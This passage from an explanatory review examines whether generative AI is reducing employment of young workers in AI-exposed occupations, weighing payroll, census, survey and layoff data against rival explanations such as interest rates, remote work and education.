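The term $\alpha$ captures each firm's usual mix of workers, and $\beta$ captures anything that changes employment across the whole firm in a given month, such as a funding squeeze. The term $\gamma$ is the remaining change in employment in exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed quintile at the same firm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, November version) uses this as its main evidence that the decline did not simply reflect trouble at particular firms.

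The estimate for the most exposed quintile was the result most sensitive to data revisions. The 2026 version improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. Under the same rules for including firms as in August 2025, the estimate shrank from −11.7 log points to −5.3, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. (For changes this small, a log point is close to 1%.) It shrank even though the new data cover eleven more months in which the simple gap widened. The estimate for the fourth quintile did not shrink, going from −10.5 to −12.8.

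With looser rules that admit more firms, both estimates are statistically significant, at −6.8 for the most exposed quintile and −11.3 for the fourth. If AI exposure were driving the decline, one would expect the most exposed quintile to do worst. The fourth quintile's largest occupations in the ADP data are sales managers, operations managers and supervisors, which are not the junior jobs people usually worry about chatbots replacing.

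The firm-level estimates are well below 19%, which suggests that much of the simple gap comes from differences between firms. AI could still cause some of those differences, since a company that adopts AI might slow hiring in every occupation, and $\beta$ would absorb the effect.

### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the interest-rate increases that began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, explain the decline better than AI does. Job postings in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Nearly half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched its business version of ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance, and professional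 and technical services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Those industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile and less than 2% in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a regression across occupations. It compares employment growth for 22–25-year-olds in the most and least exposed quintiles, then controls for other features of the occupations. A value of −0.179 means employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. Standard errors are in brackets.

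| Controls | Firms in the data since 2018 (main sample) | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Interest-rate exposure | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.174 (0.038) |
| Remote work | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.185 (0.047) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
| All three | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

Controlling for interest rates leaves the main estimate almost unchanged, at −0.178. This is weaker evidence against an interest-rate explanation than it seems, because the control is based on how employment in each occupation responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing work such as construction. If the 2022 increases affected software and finance companies in a new way, the control would miss that effect.

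The timing since then is a better reply, because interest rates stabilized and then fell while the gap kept widening through June 2026. But in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 with firm-level controls, and they concede that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

### The pandemic boom and earlier trends

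Young people's employment in exposed occupations was already changing before ChatGPT. In 2020 it held up far better than in the least exposed occupations, presumably because office staff could work from home while employers cut manual and service jobs. By mid-2020, employment in the most exposed quintile had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, relative to 2018–2019 levels. It has since lost about 30 points, which erased the pandemic gain and left it about 17 points behind the least exposed quintile.

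The November 2025 version reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in earlier years. The 2026 version, using firms with records back to 2018, shows that it did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap had returned to its old level by November 2022, and that a simple correction should have stopped there. The argument is reasonable, but its two-year baseline is too short to show whether exposed occupations were already in a longer decline.

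Over-hiring could also push employment in the youngest group below its old level for a while, because someone hired at 23 in 2021 is now about 28 and may hold a job that a new graduate would otherwise have filled. If so, employment at ages 26 to 30 should have grown faster in exposed occupations. It grew about 5 points more slowly, though that difference is within the margin of error. The gap is also not confined to the technology industry, where over-hiring drew the most attention. Among firms with records since 2021, the estimate is −0.193 for the full sample, −0.190 without computer occupations and −0.166 without technology firms.

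Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reach a less favorable conclusion in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, using unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025. The risk of claiming benefits in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. They found a large effect of exposure after the release when they ignored interest rates, but it was no longer significant when they let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure.

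Two features of the test limit what it can rule out. Interest rates were low for most of the years before ChatGPT and high for most of the time after it, so a regression can't easily separate the effect of rates from that of AI. Unemployment insurance claims also mostly miss people looking for a first job, the group that is losing out according to the ADP study. Rising claims would indicate more separations, which the ADP records don't show either.

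Frank and colleagues also examined LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gaps opened before late 2022. This timing makes it harder to attribute the start of the decline to AI, though AI may have prolonged it.

### Remote work

Many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, and managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which uses online profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work.

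Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression as Lambert and Schindler on the ADP data and got the opposite result. With both AI exposure and remote work included, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure lowered the junior share of new hires by 0.64 percentage points in 2022 and 1.52 points in 2025, relative to 2019. Remote work had no clear negative effect. The two studies use different samples and define "junior" differently. The ADP replication uses age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority rating for each role.

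However, the replication doesn't clearly show an effect of AI. The same AI coefficient was −0.59 in 2018, so it can move by more than half a point in a year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. A more persuasive finding is that the gap among young workers also appears in occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

### Education

Education is the only control that greatly weakens the result. Adding the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree cuts the main estimate from −0.179 to −0.091. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to −0.080, which is no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, so the data are consistent with no gap or one as large as the original.

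Whether to control for education depends on why graduate jobs weakened. If employers hired fewer recent graduates because school closures during the pandemic left them less prepared, the decline would look like an AI effect, since graduates tend to work in exposed occupations. Education would then be a confounder, and the estimate that controls for it, −0.091, would be closer to the truth. If employers instead hire fewer graduates because AI is good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, AI would be acting through education, and controlling for education would remove much of the effect the study is meant to measure.

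The data can't fully separate these cases because AI exposure and the share of workers with degrees overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. That pattern is hard to attribute to poorly prepared graduates. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference. This result is at least as consistent with a general problem in graduate hiring as with an effect of AI.

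### A general hiring slowdown

Young people suffer most when employers stop hiring, whatever the reason. Iscenko and Curto Millet give the extreme example of an occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires and dismisses nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so the 22–25 group loses its 22-year-olds and shrinks by a quarter, while every other age group stays the same size. They also find that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which one would not expect if AI were replacing only beginners.

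The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* describes the national labor market as "low-hire, low-fire." Between April 2023 and the paper's publication in June 2026, the employment rate of new college graduates entering the labor market fell 3.2 percentage points, while the rate for people aged 25 to 64 barely changed. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that employment rates have lagged for young adults at every level of education, not just college graduates.

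A general slowdown explains why young workers are doing worse than older ones, but it doesn't as easily explain why young workers in exposed occupations are doing worse than other young workers. One possible reason is that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze shrinks their 22–25 group by a larger share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, where the difference in starting ages should matter less. They found a similar gap in both, although the younger sample is small and volatile.

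The slowdown and AI could also both be causes. The first St. Louis Fed article calls the business cycle the "primary force", but the next in the series, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's district to "AI job demand".

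## Tests in government surveys, hiring records and company data

The ADP study follows a selected group of established employers, so the gap it shows between exposed and less exposed young workers might not hold in the wider economy. Researchers can test this with several government data sets, though each lacks something the payroll records have.

### Hiring records by industry

The Census Bureau compiles its Quarterly Workforce Indicators from the wage reports that employers file for state unemployment insurance. The indicators cover nearly all private employers, including the start-ups missing from the main ADP sample. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used them to track workers aged 22 to 24. The records don't give occupations, so the paper ranked each industry-state pair by its exposure to AI.

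In the most exposed fifth of industries, young people's employment fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after regression adjustments. Employment in less exposed industries held steady. It should have risen if large numbers of young people had moved there. The ADP study found a 15% shortfall at about the same point, though it groups workers by occupation rather than industry.

As in the ADP data, the decline came mainly from reduced hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is a ratio:

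$$\text{hiring rate} = \frac{\text{hires}}{\text{employment}}$$

If an industry that employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year cuts hiring to 35, and its young workforce shrinks to 88, its hiring rate returns to about 40% even though it hires five fewer people a year. Young workers' earnings growth also slowed slightly in the most exposed industries. That slowdown is a little more informative than the flat pay trends in the ADP study, because wage reports include bonuses and ADP's base pay doesn't.

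A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, and a slump in those sectors could look like an AI effect. Tucker found the same association within most sectors, which helps. He also used a "triple difference", which compares young workers with older ones in the same industries. With Δ as the change in employment after ChatGPT's release, it is roughly

$$(\Delta_{\text{young}}-\Delta_{\text{older}})_{\text{exposed}} - (\Delta_{\text{young}}-\Delta_{\text{older}})_{\text{less exposed}}$$

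The triple difference cancels out industry troubles that hit all ages equally. Job gains and replacement hiring for young workers still dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released. But the triple difference also gives some evidence that employment, hiring and separations had begun to shift earlier, around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons.

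The abrupt drop is also hard to attribute to AI, because few employers could have handed beginners' work to a chatbot in the first months after the release. Some may have paused hiring in anticipation, but anything else that reduced junior hiring in late 2022 would produce the same pattern.

Tucker found that highly exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Such changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025, or at most 3 percentage points of the 12% figure. That leaves at least 9 points for AI, remote work, education and other causes.

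### The American Community Survey

The American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey much larger than the monthly household survey, records both age and occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the ADP data for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, employment growth among 22–25-year-olds was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the survey, it was only 2.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

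The ADP sample contains only full-time employees, but limiting the survey to similar workers barely changes its estimate. The table shows the gap by industry for that narrower group.

| Industry | ADP | Survey, official weights | Survey, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.132 | −0.019 | −0.042 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −0.231 | −0.213 | −0.244 |
| Goods production | −0.037 | +0.057 | +0.056 |
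| Trade, transportation and utilities | −0.109 | −0.049 | −0.097 |
| Education, health and public administration | −0.074 | +0.245 | +0.112 |
| Leisure and other services | −0.080 | −0.015 | −0.042 |

The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services. Those industries employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample but only 22% of those in the survey. This difference in industry mix explains little of the overall discrepancy, since weighting ADP's industry gaps by the survey's employment shares only moves the result from about −0.13 to −0.11.

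Most of the disagreement between the survey and the ADP data is in education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the survey shows young people's employment rising 13% in the quintile most exposed to AI and falling 12% in the least exposed, while the ADP data show growth in both.

The survey's weights may explain part of that fall. As in the household survey, they follow the Census Bureau's population estimates. The bureau substantially revised those estimates for 2024, mainly because it had improved its method for counting net immigration. If each respondent in a group stands for 95 people instead of 100, the group's estimated employment falls 5% even if the same number of respondents have jobs.

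The revision especially affected people who live in a home that someone else owns or rents. They make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed, and average weights fell more in the least exposed quintile. The official figures may therefore understate growth in less exposed jobs, which would make the gap look too small. The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages across these years where possible, but measuring employment growth requires totals.

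Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the overall gap, to −0.042, but that is still only a third of the ADP figure, and raw counts change with who answers the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap appears specific to their sample. Applying their 19% to all young Americans would be a mistake, although the survey supports a large gap in white-collar industries. The survey can't yet test what happened after 2024, when the ADP gap widened to about −0.205.

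### Unemployment and job-finding

The monthly household survey is more current. Massenkoff and McCrory used it to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. The gap has widened slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They estimate that their test could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. A doubling from 3% to 6%, comparable to the national increase in the 2007–09 recession, should be visible. But the exposed group is a quarter of the labor force, or more than 40 million people, so the test could miss nearly 400,000 more unemployed people. The groups also differ in ways that affect unemployment. Before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate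 degree.

Massenkoff and McCrory then looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2% a month started one in an unexposed occupation, and that rate stayed stable. The rate for highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for highly exposed occupations was 14% below its 2022 level, though this result is barely statistically significant. They found no such decline among older workers. Some of the young people who didn't start jobs in these occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other ones or gone back to school.

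Dallas Fed economists found a similar pattern with a different design. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, divided occupations into thirds by their Eloundou scores and averaged the survey over 12 months to reduce noise. The employment share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. (The San Francisco Fed's page of the same title repeats this study's summary, so it is not a second test.)

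The decline came from a drop in the share of people entering the labor force who found an exposed job in their first month, not from layoffs. For young people, that share fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023. Unemployed young people in exposed occupations found work about as often as other groups did. Atkinson and Yamco report that past business cycles do not show this pattern, which is some evidence that a general hiring slowdown is not the only cause.

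They calculate that even if each of the missing jobs had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by 0.1 percentage point, or roughly 170,000 people. That increase is too small for Massenkoff and McCrory's test to detect.

### People who never get the job

Unemployment rates by occupation also miss people who have never worked in the occupation they want to enter, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. In Atkinson and Yamco's example, a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

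Suppose employers hire 20 fewer graduates as programmers. Eight of those graduates have never worked, so the survey records no occupation for them. Seven last worked in restaurants, so it counts them as unemployed restaurant workers. The other five go back to school and leave the labor force. Unemployment rises among restaurant workers and stays the same among programmers, so comparing the two would suggest that programmers, the group more exposed to AI, are doing better.

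One way around this is to classify people by what they studied. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) score each college major by the occupations its recent graduates usually enter. If 60% of a major's graduates enter jobs with an exposure of 0.7 and 40% enter jobs with an exposure of 0.3, the major scores 0.54. A graduate keeps that score whether or not they find a job. According to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), the most exposed new graduates' initial employment fell 5 percentage points and their earnings fell 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

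The effects are large, and the design captures the people whom unemployment rates by occupation miss. But it can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes that affected the same majors, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology.

Other studies of graduates are more reassuring. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign that students were avoiding exposed degrees or that young graduates were working outside their fields. That can be consistent with Orr and colleagues' result, because a programmer who joins a school district instead of a software company changes sector but not occupation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates. The share of these graduates working in jobs that don't require a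 degree has risen slightly in three years but remains lower than in 2017.

### Studies of all workers

Studies that cover workers of every age mostly find no effect of AI on employment. The Yale Budget Lab's update of October 14, 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also tracks the mix of occupations, reasoning that a major restructuring of work would change it. So far, changes in that mix have not clearly followed AI's arrival.

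That measure would miss some kinds of harm. For example, if companies stop hiring junior accountants but keep more senior ones, the number of accountants stays the same. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that a separate study by the lab, which adjusts for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations, also found no relationship between AI exposure and total employment.

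EIG (2025) reached the same conclusion using five measures of exposure and several outcomes besides employment. The agreement across measures matters because different measures can count different desk jobs as exposed.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found more movement by looking at flows between jobs. They combined the household survey with the government's job-openings survey, and used data on AI adoption as well as exposure. Job-finding and job-switching rates fell more for workers with high exposure and adoption than for other groups. These workers also changed what they did within their jobs more often. Employers may be reorganizing work around AI without employing fewer people, at least at first.

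All these comparisons use existing occupations. AI could also create new ones, as Brookings points out in a review of the research, so these tests would count the losses but could miss some of the gains.

### Companies that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't seems more direct than comparing occupations. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) of the Ramp Economics Lab study companies' AI spending alongside changes in their workforces. Spending records show that a company has bought AI, which an exposure score can't show. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used résumés and job postings instead. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, their study found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. Junior postings also increasingly left out tasks that AI could do.

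But companies choose whether to adopt AI. One that has already decided to cut costs may buy AI and stop hiring graduates in the same quarter, while a fast-growing one may adopt AI early because it has money to spend. Employees at a company counted as a non-adopter may also use AI through personal accounts.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead when the firms compete with each other. Suppose an adopter grows from 100 employees to 105 by taking customers from a non-adopting rival, which shrinks from 100 to 90. AI then appears to raise employment by 15 percentage points, even though the two firms together have lost five jobs.

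Denmark has better data for this kind of test. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about AI and linked their answers to government records of employment and pay. They found the same age pattern as in the ADP study, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a worker's firm encouraged AI use. This is among the more serious evidence against an AI explanation, but it is not decisive for the United States, because Danish employers may use AI differently and encouragement is only a rough measure of how much work AI has taken over.

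Johnston and Makridis (2026) even find gains. Using US data through 2024, they associate greater AI exposure with higher employment in a sector. FAI's *The Bottom Rung* offers an explanation like the one for cash machines and bank tellers: when AI makes labor more productive, employers may want more of it. If AI cuts the labor needed per unit of output by a share $a$, and lower prices raise output by a share $g$, then

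$$\frac{\text{labor needed after AI}}{\text{labor needed before}} = (1-a)(1+g)$$

If each unit of output takes 20% less labor, employment rises 4% when output grows 30% but falls 12% when output grows only 10%. Johnston and Makridis's result is compatible with Tucker's, since a sector can add experienced workers while hiring fewer beginners. Exposed sectors may have been growing for other reasons, so the result doesn't show that AI caused the gains.

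### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times October's number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍* (2026). The total attributed to AI in the first eleven months was 142,393, up 160% from a year earlier and 21% of all announced cuts.

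Much of the increase in AI's share of announced job cuts comes from a fall in other cuts. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts all announced cuts at 692,510 through November, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. Cuts attributed to AI rose from about 55,000 to 142,000, while all others fell from about 1.1 million to 550,000. The AI total is less than 0.1% of the labor force.

The monthly figures are also erratic because a few large announcements can dominate them, even though employers may carry out the cuts over several years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, thinks the mix of companies citing AI has changed. He notes in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers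 now cite it, as well as technology companies.

A company's stated reason for job cuts is weak evidence of their cause. Some executives may prefer to tell investors that the company is automating rather than admit that sales are poor, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Announcements of job cuts also leave out reduced hiring.

Researchers can use unemployment insurance claims to study layoffs without relying on employers' explanations. Hyman and colleagues (2026) of the California Policy Lab examined California claims and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college educations, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In the ADP data, by contrast, separations did not rise. But researchers still have to infer AI's role from a worker's exposure, so they can't use the claims to separate AI's effects from other pressures on the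 same occupations.

### What federal data cannot link

No regular federal source combines a worker's age and occupation, movements in and out of jobs, and the employer's use of AI.

| Source | Age | Occupation | Hires and separations | Employer's AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | Yes | Yes | Partly, in small samples | No |
| American Community Survey | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Yes | No | Yes | No |
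| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | No | Yes | No | No |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | No | No | No | Yes |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics exposure categories describe occupations, so they don't show what any employer does with AI. If employers added an occupation code to the wage reports they already file, researchers could run a national version of the ADP study. The Census Bureau could then link those records to its survey of businesses' AI use, much as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark.

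Legislators have concentrated on disclosure instead. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. As introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large employers and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled for that reason. Reporting unfilled positions would cover reduced hiring, but employers would decide for themselves what counts as "because of AI", and many may not know why they hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.
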